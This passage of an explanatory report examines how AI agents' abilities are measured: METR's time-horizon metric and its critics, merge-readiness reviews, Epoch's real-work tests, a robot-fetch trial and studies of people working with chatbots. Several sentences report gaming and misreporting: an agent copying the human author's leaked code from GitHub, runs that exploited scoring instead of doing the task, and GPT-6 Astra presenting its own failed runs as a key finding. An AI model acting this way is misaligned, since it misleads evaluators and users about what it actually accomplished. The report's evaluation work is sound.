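Tests of agents working alone mostly avoid the problem of finding people willing to work without AI. Researchers need such people only once, to time each task, and can then run every new agent on the same tasks. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure from such tests.

### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks in three sets. The shortest 66 take people 30 seconds or less, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours. An hour-long task might be writing a script that converts data from one format to another, where the person has to work out the rules from examples. The last seven are research tasks that take eight hours each.

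METR paid professionals to do most of the longer tasks, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. The professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. For most tasks, METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to one very slow person than an ordinary average is. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks.

Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure. If a task was scored on a sliding scale, the agent had to reach a threshold set at human level to succeed.

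Finally, METR fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates each agent's success rate to the length of the task. It can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is how long the task takes people and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the time horizon.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, h was 59 minutes, and the task length at which it succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes. These two lengths give a β of about 1, which means that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). On this curve, the success rate falls gradually, with no sharp cutoff at an hour, from about 66% on half-hour tasks to 33% on two-hour tasks and 11% on eight-hour tasks.

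### Contractors and maintainers

The people METR timed knew their field but were new to the particular task. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix a small set of issues in METR's own code and compared their times with those of the staff who maintain it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

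If the same ratio held everywhere, a 59-minute time horizon would correspond to only 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work. That could explain a good part of the 2025 puzzle, since the developers in METR's trial were working on projects they knew well. But the ratio comes from only a few issues, and it probably shrinks as tasks get longer. Three hours for a contractor to learn the code would greatly lengthen a ten-minute fix but barely affect a month-long project.

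### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give METR's latest position in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The researchers added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended.

The length of tasks that models can finish has kept growing exponentially when the answers can be checked. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3 times at the seven-month doubling time in METR's 2025 paper.

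Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

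METR (2026) took a similar view of Claude Mythos 5.2 in its summary of a pre-release test. It called the model a substantial step up from Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was less certain about other work, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to merge

METR's August 2025 comparison tested how much the scoring method affects results. Its 18 tasks came from two open-source projects, with 15 from a library of 8 million lines of code. Each task had taken the original developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent didn't see the tests that would score it.

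One task was to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting emoji and other characters that a computer stores as several codes. The human author had written 26 test cases for it, including some for empty text and negative positions. These tests can show whether the function works, but not whether the agent wrote adequate tests of its own or documented the function.

The agent's pass rate on these tests was 38% (95% interval: 19% to 57%), while METR found none of the 15 pull requests it reviewed ready to merge. An agent with a true rate of 18% mergeable work would produce 0 out of 15 about one time in 20, so this result doesn't show that the agent could never do mergeable work. But the gap between the two ways of scoring is large.

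The reviewers looked for five kinds of fault:

| Fault | In the 11 runs that failed the tests | In the 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for major parts | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as fragile or long-winded code | 64% | 50% |

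Every pull request had at least three of these faults, and the average was 3.8. Faults outside the core function were about as common in runs that passed as in runs that failed. This is weak evidence because only four runs passed, but it suggests that passing the tests doesn't reveal much about the rest of the work.

The reviewer still judged the core function wrong in one of the four passing runs. In the other three, the function worked and only testing, documentation and tidying remained. METR estimated that the four runs needed an average of 26 minutes of repair, and that each needed at least 15.

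The 38% pass rate is also close to the 43% that METR's curve predicts for a task of 78 minutes, the average time the original developers took. METR takes this as substantial evidence that the tasks weren't unusually hard for the agent, at least in their core logic.

But the 78 minutes are maintainers' time. If contractors would have needed 5 to 18 times as long, the curve predicts a success rate between 4% and 13%. The agent did much better than that, perhaps because knowledge of the project mattered less here. METR checked the task descriptions and judged that they required no private knowledge, since these projects hold their discussions in public and document their code well. So the ratio from METR's own code doesn't seem to apply to every project.

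METR gives several reasons not to generalize too far from the comparison. Both projects are large and mature, with stricter standards than most software needs. METR picked tasks for which the human author had written many tests, and such tasks may be unusually well defined. The agent had only basic tools, and METR spent only a few hours improving the agent's prompts. Better prompts, with good examples from the project, might have fixed some of the faults.

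Documentation and tidy code might matter less once agents do most of the maintenance. METR thinks this is somewhat unlikely, because both are useful to anyone working on a growing project.

METR later had maintainers judge solutions to SWE-bench, a standard set of tasks from open-source projects. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the solutions that had passed the tests, citing code quality and broken conventions. If they rejected the same share across a whole benchmark, they would accept about 37% of the solutions from an agent that scored 75%.

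The two results, half and 0 out of 15, conflict less than they seem to, because only four of the pull requests in the first comparison had passed the tests. If each of those had an even chance of acceptance, all four would be rejected about 6% of the time. The agents and projects may also have differed. Maintainers also reject people's code or ask for changes, so 100% acceptance isn't a fair standard for agents.

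### Real work graded by people

Passing a project's tests is only one kind of work. Other researchers have given agents tasks from ordinary jobs and had people grade the results.

In its October 2026 round of tests, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a list of requirements based on the standards they would apply to an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

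*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts a 65% score as a failed task, because an employee who handed in such work would have to revise it. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a token budget, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, but it produced a cluttered chart.

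An agent that meets 65% of requirements on average can finish far fewer than 65% of its tasks. If a task has ten requirements and the agent has a 65% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all ten is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1%. To finish half of such tasks, it would need to meet each requirement about 93% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster in the same tasks, so an agent with a 65% average could finish more than 1% of tasks.

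In November, Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees. Two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general AI capability.

Epoch's choice of tasks makes AI look somewhat less capable than it is. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove each task that agents learn to do, only tasks they can't do will remain. The results are good evidence that these models can't replace Epoch's staff, but a poor measure of how much of Epoch's work the models can do.

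The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, using paid work from outside a research group. A reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article quotes early scores of 2.5% for the best agent and 1.7% for GPT-5, which are too old to measure current agents. In about 46% of the failures, the work was below a professional standard, and in another 36%, the files were incomplete or unusable.

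OpenAI has something closer to a measurement of daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers how its researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents completed research tasks with no human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
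|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depended more on the kind of task than on its length. They succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These tasks come from real work, which is a big advantage over a benchmark. But researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and their choices change over time. The agents improved less than it appears if researchers got better at picking suitable tasks between March and October, and more if researchers came to trust them with harder work. A researcher may also step in because of a new idea, even though the agent was doing fine.

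### Omissions that raise or lower the score

Automatic scoring is the best-documented reason that tests overstate competence, at least if competence means producing work that somebody can use as it is. Another reason is that task descriptions are tidy. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation was new or the agent had to coordinate with others in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

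Each extra point of messiness lowered agents' success rates by roughly 8 percentage points relative to what task length would predict. If that relationship stayed linear, raising the messiness score from 3.2 to 9 would lower success rates by about 47 points. But METR has no data on tasks that messy, and the relationship can't stay linear for long because success rates can't fall below zero. Agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 points in both groups over about two years.

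Leaked solutions also raise scores. In METR's August 2025 comparison, the agent several times found the human author's finished code on GitHub, which hosts both projects. METR excluded those runs and manually checked the other runs on the same tasks. It keeps most of its time-horizon tasks private so that developers won't train models on them, by accident or on purpose. METR also uses language models and keyword searches to find runs in which an agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and several people review the suspicious ones.

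Other omissions make agents look worse than they are. An agent working alone usually can't ask what an unclear instruction means. In the billing example, the maintainer could have explained the company's date order to the first agent in ten seconds, which might have raised the agent's success rate from zero to nearly 100%.

A small budget can stop an agent before it finishes. METR checks for this after each evaluation, but users may still spend far more than evaluators do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI researchers are spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. That pays for many retries and checks, although some of the money presumably goes to routine work that a cheaper setup would do just as well.

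Weak elicitation could have a similar effect, but METR has some evidence that the loss is small. It tried two commercial agents, Codex and Claude Code, in place of its own scaffolds and found no significant difference. Project-specific instructions could still help, and METR suspects they would have in August 2025.

Nobody has measured all of these effects on the same tasks, so we can't add them up to get a corrected score. Automatic scores are probably too high for someone who wants code that is ready to merge, because the drop under human review is large and METR has found it twice. The omissions that lower scores matter more when judging what a patient, well-funded attacker could do with a model, because the attacker doesn't need tidy documentation and can try as often as the money allows.

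### Critics of the time-horizon graph

METR's graph of time horizons against release dates has been influential. The AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin's critique in Transformer. Researchers, engineers and businesspeople often post the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

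METR says an eight-hour time horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs, and it gives three reasons. The human times come from people who know little about the project, the tasks come mostly from software, and most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a program can't score. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

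Critics also object to the calculation. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet had an estimated time horizon of only 59 minutes. The model failed every task between two and four hours long, which lowered the whole curve. There were only six samples in that range, mostly cybersecurity contests, so the failures may reflect a weakness in cybersecurity rather than difficulty with tasks of that length.

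METR has since enlarged its task set and, in January 2026, used it to recalculate the time horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The new results generally fell within the old confidence intervals. This supports the stated margins of error, but the intervals were wide to begin with. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* reports that one of the 2025 paper's authors has also answered critics of the method and maintains that the central findings stand.

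The larger set soon became too easy as well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The set had few very long tasks, and researchers had often guessed how long people would need for them. In March, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had just cut its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

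The growth rate seems more reliable than any single time horizon. If every human time in the data were double what it should be, every time horizon would be too, but the time it takes for them to double wouldn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by reanalysing METR's data, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's contractors were unusually fast or slow.

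ErnestScribbler also found that the way METR handles failed human attempts makes agents look less capable. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, so a task that half the people fail can look easier than it is. Accounting for the failures raised time horizons by 28% to 47%.

Errors leave the trend unchanged only if they affect short and long tasks equally. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, for example, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and time horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data. Guessed times for the longest tasks could also distort the trend, since recent models' results depend heavily on those tasks.

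Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the graph with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, time horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as the one Naam derives from OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as the one for Google. Naam estimated the METR-scale time horizons from Epoch's capability index, not from METR's own measurements. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

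The choice of 80% has a big effect on the comparison. Fitting METR's curve to the OpenAI percentages in the table above, and treating the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives roughly these results:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% figure doubled about every five months, a rate between METR's 2025 estimate and its latest one. The 80% figure hardly grew, as Naam says, because the curve became flatter. Each curve here is based on only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, so they are much less certain.

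Tasks that no agent could complete would also distort the 80% figure, and critics have raised this objection to Naam's argument. If a fifth of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible, or the researchers cancel them halfway, even a perfect agent can't succeed more than 80% of the time. Its 80% time horizon would be close to zero, even if it could do very long tasks.

Even at 50%, OpenAI's 2.2 hours is about one-eighteenth of the 40-hour week reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. Part of this difference may come from whose time each counts. If OpenAI estimated how long its own researchers would need, it counted insiders' time, and METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. That ratio probably shrinks on longer tasks, so it's unlikely to explain the whole difference. Messier tasks and stricter standards could account for the rest.

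## What happens when people, agents and pairs do the same task?

METR's two studies from early 2025 differed in too many ways to be compared directly. A cleaner design keeps the task and scoring the same and changes only who does the work: a person alone, an agent alone, or a person with the agent.

### Separating competence from the cost of working together

In an assisted run, a person works on a task with AI and can prompt it, correct it, ignore it or take over. In an autonomous run, the agent gets its instructions and works until it stops, and it can't ask anyone questions along the way.

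Let h be the average score of people working alone, a the agent's score alone, and c the score of people working with the agent. If the scoring rule and the limits are the same for all three, then

$$\text{uplift} = c - h \qquad\qquad \text{what the person adds} = c - a$$

A productivity trial measures only the uplift people get from an agent, and an autonomous evaluation measures only the agent's score when it works alone. Suppose people score 50 alone and 60 with an agent. The trial would find an uplift of 10 points whether the agent scores 40 or 80 alone. If it scores 40, the person and the agent each contribute something the other lacks. If it scores 80, the agent is very competent, and working with a person lowers the score by 20 points.

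The same reasoning applies to time, as long as the finished work is equally good. If an agent alone takes 10 minutes and a person with the same agent takes 40, most of the extra 30 minutes is overhead.

Running all three groups is difficult because each group needs different people, and small groups may differ by chance. The agent also works "alone" only to a degree, since somebody has to write its prompt and choose its tools.

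### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day trial from that August. Eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none with much experience with robots, tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly assigned four to a team that could use Claude and four to a team that couldn't.

The teams started by steering the robot with the manufacturer's controller. Then they had to connect their own computers to it, get data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to track the robot's position, detect the ball, and get the robot to fetch it without anyone steering.

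The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the team without it finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot. There are several ways to connect, and websites describe them with varying accuracy. The team without Claude believed a false claim online and gave up on the easiest way. The organizers eventually gave that team a hint. Without the hint, the gap would probably have been larger.

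The team without Claude was faster at writing the steering program and at tracking the robot's position. The team with Claude had nearly solved the tracking problem in about the same time, but its coordinates were flipped. It switched to a different approach, which failed, and then returned to fix the bug. It also wrote about nine times as much code, partly for side projects. But its steering program was easier to use because it showed live video, while the other program showed occasional still images.

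Before the trial, Anthropic staff had checked whether the model, Claude Opus 4.1, could do the tasks alone, and it got stuck connecting to the robot. So in 2025, people working with the model did better than people or the model alone.

In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) returned to the robot in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. They left out the tasks that needed a person at the controls and ran the rest three times. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, approved commands and let the model go on to each new task.

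| Who did the work | Four tasks that both teams had finished | Those four plus ball detection or tracking, whichever only one team finished |
|---|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes | Not finished |
| People with Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

The last column adds a fifth task, which only the team with Claude had finished. On these tasks, Opus 4.7 alone was about 20 times as fast as the faster human team. The difference in human effort was even larger. Four people working for 181 minutes put in up to 12 hours between them, while the researcher spent at most ten minutes attending to the model.

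No team has tried the tasks with Opus 4.7, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from removing people. A team would probably have been slower than the model alone, since people need time to read and decide, but that is a guess.

The model still couldn't make the robot fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but pushed too clumsily to bring it back. People using the hand controller could bring it back with some practice, because they could see the ball drifting and adjust. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball automatically. Ilie and colleagues think current models could very likely do the same with more time and better scaffolding.

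With only one team per condition, the twofold difference in 2025 could partly reflect who was on which team, though that can't plausibly explain a twentyfold difference. The participants also used Claude every day at work. Those who had to work without it said this felt strange, and some felt their coding had become less sharp, so people who had never relied on AI might have done better without it. The result is solid for connecting to an existing robot and writing simple programs for it, which is a small part of robotics.

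Ilie and colleagues describe a pattern in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally models do the work alone. This pattern fits most of the robot tasks. But a reader of the 2025 trial couldn't have known how soon the last stage would come, because a model could give people a twofold uplift without being able to do the job by itself.

### Two models and one script

METR began using fixed tasks after developers in its late-2025 trial held back work they didn't want to do without AI. Its paper *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data). People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in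 eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

This ratio measures only what the newer model added for people who already had a good model. It also counts only active human time, which excludes hours when, for example, the agent runs experiments overnight. The project as a whole could therefore speed up by more or less than 1.8 times.

Working 1.8 times as fast also doesn't make the final script 1.8 times as good, because progress on such a problem usually slows down as people use up the easy improvements. Suppose each doubling of working time cuts the script's running time by another 10%. Then after eight hours, the script from the group with the better model would run in only about 9% less time than the other group's.

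To separate the models' competence from the effort of working with them, researchers would compare these results with autonomous runs of both models on the same script. If Fable 5 alone got as far as people did with it, the 1.8 would mostly reflect a better agent, with people adding little. If it got stuck early, the people's ideas or corrections would matter a lot. Anyone can also measure success at speeding up a script, and agents tend to do best on tasks like that. The pilot is more useful as a trial of the method than as an estimate of how much faster research in general has become.

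### Agents and people on the same budget

Agents and the experiments they run also cost money. In July, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent would achieve more on a smaller budget, and people would on a larger one. Unlike the time horizon, which counts tasks passed or failed, this measure uses a continuous score and includes the cost of tokens, computing and wages.

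METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Based on interviews with two of them and a language model's estimates, METR calculated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% improvement.

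Six models then worked alone, starting from the March 2026 record and spending up to $10,000 each over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR found no gain when it repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which gave them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120 if a 1% improvement by people cost $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it cost $10,000. The project's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth merging. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test didn't include newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5.

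METR also drew a hypothetical third curve, based on no data, for people working with an agent. If people choose well when to use the agent, they should do at least as well on any budget as a person or an agent alone. METR adds that this may not hold in practice, and cites its own early-2025 trial.

A made-up example shows how. An agent finds a 1% improvement for $1,000 and then nothing more, while people get 1% for every $2,500. Assume that the agent's improvement doesn't use up any that people would have found. If the pair spends x dollars on the agent and k dollars on overhead out of a budget B, its total gain is

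$$g_{\text{pair}} = g_{\text{agent}}(x) + g_{\text{person}}(B - x - k)$$

With $5,000, people alone gain 2% and the agent alone gains 1%. With no overhead, the pair spends $1,000 on the agent and $4,000 on human work and gains 2.6%. But ten hours of prompting and checking at $150 an hour would cost $1,500 and reduce the pair's gain to 2%, the same as people alone. With any more overhead, the pair would gain less than people alone.

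Checking results on this problem takes substantial work. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, mostly small changes to settings, and timings vary enough between runs to make useless changes look good. METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times.

### Doctors and patients using a chatbot

Comparisons are cleaner in medicine than in software because researchers can give people and models the same written cases and score their answers the same way. The models in these studies answered questions without using tools, so they were chatbots rather than agents.

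In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases. They randomly assigned each physician to use either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. Graders scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, their evidence for and against each, and their proposed next steps.

The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt that the researchers had written, had a median score of 92%. It scored an estimated 16 points or so higher than the physicians without it, with an interval from 2 to 30. Access to a model that was much better than they were at this test therefore barely improved the physicians' scores.

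One likely reason is that the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case and a careful prompt, while physicians could ask whatever they liked and ignore answers that contradicted their own diagnosis. The scoring may also have favoured the model's long written reasoning. The case writers had already picked out the relevant findings, which is a large part of a doctor's job. Goh and colleagues warn against using the result to support diagnosis without a doctor.

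The loss doesn't always occur, even with the same model. In a second trial, published in 2025, Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians cases about managing patients. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2), though physicians using it spent about two minutes longer on each case. Their scores differed from those of GPT-4 alone by less than a point. The interval on that difference is about eight points either way, so the physicians may still have improved or worsened GPT-4's performance.

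Members of the public lost far more. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to say what might be wrong and how to seek help, such as by seeing a family doctor or calling an ambulance. Some could use one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

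Working alone from the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models were right about where to seek help 56.3% of the time, and people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time. People with a model did no better than the control group on either question.

People left out important symptoms when describing their case to a model, and they didn't always include the right condition in their answer when the model suggested it. The 94.9% therefore depends on someone having written a complete description. A sick person at home has no such text to paste in, so a test of the model alone can't predict what that person will get from it. Better questions from the model or a short form asking for the important symptoms might help.

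Some evidence suggests that doctors add less to a model's answers as models improve. For *HealthBench* (2025), a set of health conversations with detailed scoring rules, Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI asked physicians to improve answers written by models. The physicians improved the answers from September 2024 models but not those from April 2025 models. A language model did the scoring, and it may have missed improvements that a patient would value. All of these models are old by now, so the results are better evidence of how people use a strong model than of how good current models are.

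### When does a person make the result better?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Their meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), compares the pair with whichever did better alone. It measures differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared.

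On average, pairs did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39). Pairs beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, a person is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on the right answer in 63% of cases and disagree in 34%. If the person settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair gets 63 + 17 = 80% right, which is better than the person and worse than the AI. To beat the AI, the person has to pick the right side in more than 79% of disagreements:

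$$\frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h) + h(1-a)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.79$$

If the person is the one who is right 90% of the time, the threshold is the same but much easier to reach. Sticking to their own answer gets them to 79%, and they gain whenever the AI alerts them to a real mistake. People who tend to trust themselves will therefore do fine with a weaker AI and badly with a stronger one.

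The results also varied by type of task. Pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone on tasks where people had to choose between options, and seemed to do better on tasks where they created something, such as text. That gain was small enough to be chance, and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about coding agents, which mostly create things and can take over whole parts of a job. They also predate those agents. The loss may be slightly smaller than 0.23, because picking the better of two averages after seeing the results makes that average look slightly better than it is.

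A person's judgement is most useful on tasks that people still do better than agents. On the office tasks where Hong found that no model met Epoch's standard for employees, an employee who revises an agent's draft will probably improve it. People also scored philosophical arguments better than models did in METR's tests, so they could presumably catch some of the models' errors there.

Knowing which tasks to hand over can be more useful than checking each result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer scores for the Remote Labor Index, the test on freelance projects. Fable 5 matched or beat the freelancer on 15.8% of projects, up from 8.3% for Opus 4.8. Giving it every project would usually produce worse work, but a client who could tell in advance which projects suited it could hand over about one in six with no loss of quality and almost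 no overhead.

People also help when they know something that the agent can't find out. A maintainer who remembers why an odd line of code exists can stop the agent from deleting it, and only a patient knows where it hurts. The robot tasks needed little knowledge of this kind, because the model could test each connection to see whether it worked. This is probably part of why it did so well alone.

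As agents get better, it becomes harder for a person with no extra information to improve the results by checking them. If the AI in the example were right 99% of the time and the person still 70%, the person would have to pick the right side in about 98% of disagreements to avoid making the results worse. They would do better to accept the AI's answers and spend their time on cases where they have information it lacks.

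## How are the results misread as evidence about training environments?

A realism gap is a loss in performance caused by a specific feature that the agent's training environments lacked, such as vague instructions, unwritten knowledge or a strict reviewer. But most public arguments about a realism gap start from one trial or one test score, not from studies in which people and agents did the same task.

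A slowdown in a trial doesn't measure the gap between training environments and real work, because it is a difference between people's working times. Nor does a high benchmark score show that the gap is small, since there is no matching score on real work to compare it with. People have still drawn conclusions about the gap from both kinds of result.

### From slow developers to bad agents

Before publishing its early-2025 trial, METR worried that people would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools aren't generally capable or useful. METR (2025) reports that the staff therefore considered leading the title of the trial's main chart with the developers' overestimate of their own speed, which was statistically stronger and seemed likelier to hold in other settings. They kept the slowdown in the title because they trusted the measurement, and added details about the developers and their projects.

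Those details are easy to lose. In July 2026, more than a year after the trial, the headline of Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026) ("AI coding lowers developers' efficiency by 19%") presented the result as a general fact, although the article's summary mentions that the developers were experienced and worked on open-source projects.

Developers can lose time even when an agent succeeds, so a slowdown doesn't show that agents can't do the tasks. In the billing example, an agent that passed the tests 80% of the time still made the job take 12% longer. Becker and colleagues reported early signs that agents could often write the core function for issues from the trial's projects, and the pass rate was 38% in METR's August 2025 comparison. The trial supports a narrower claim, that these developers would probably have finished sooner without early-2025 tools on projects they knew well.

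Other readers blame the tests. The Decoder (2025) said the trial highlighted that standard benchmarks don't accurately show how AI helps developers in practice. The trial didn't test whether training environments are unrealistic too, because it didn't run any agent on both realistic and unrealistic versions of a task. They may be, and readers may infer this from the trial because training environments resemble benchmarks, with isolated tasks and automatic scoring. But slow prompting or needless checking could produce the same slowdown with an agent whose training was perfectly realistic.

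Shein (2025), in *Surprise Research Finding*, writes that agents in benchmarks often stall on minor obstacles that a developer could quickly clear. These stalls lower an agent's score, so they make benchmarks underestimate what it could do with a little help, but Shein concludes that benchmarks may overestimate AI. Automatic scoring and tidy instructions do make benchmarks overestimate it, and a trial's total time can't show which effect is larger.

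### From long tasks to a closed gap

In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that, according to METR, AI gets twice as good roughly every seven months. The doubling refers to the length of the software tasks that agents complete half the time. A reader who takes it to mean that AI is getting twice as good at everything will think that any gap between tests and real work must be closing quickly.

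Time horizons can be far shorter outside software. Kwa, writing for METR, notes that a follow-up study found similar time horizons for mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, partly because the models saw poorly. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. These differences show why one number can't describe the gap for all work, but they don't prove that training caused the weaknesses.

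An agent's time horizon can rise even as the gap between its success on tests and on real work grows. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's tasks are public, so an AI company could train on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to. Suppose this training raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 80% on the test and from 30% to 40% on real work. Both rates have improved, but the gap has doubled from 20 percentage points to 40.

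Kwa notes that METR has no tasks in which the agent talks back and forth with a person. A three-year time horizon therefore wouldn't show whether an agent could do a three-year project with a manager's regular feedback, or do the whole job with no guidance. A company that wants an agent to work with its staff needs evidence of how well the agent works with people.

Recent results fit the same pattern. In April 2026, METR announced early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which agents finished some coding tasks that would take people weeks. Yet none of the models that Hong tested in November met Epoch's standard for employees. The tasks were different, so this comparison can't measure a realism gap either. But it is a good reason not to conclude that the gap has closed because agents can finish long coding tasks.

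Nor does a 12-hour time horizon mean that a user saves 12 hours. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because errors are costly or hard to spot. If success falls with task length as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an agent with a 12-hour time horizon reaches 98% only on tasks of about 15 minutes:

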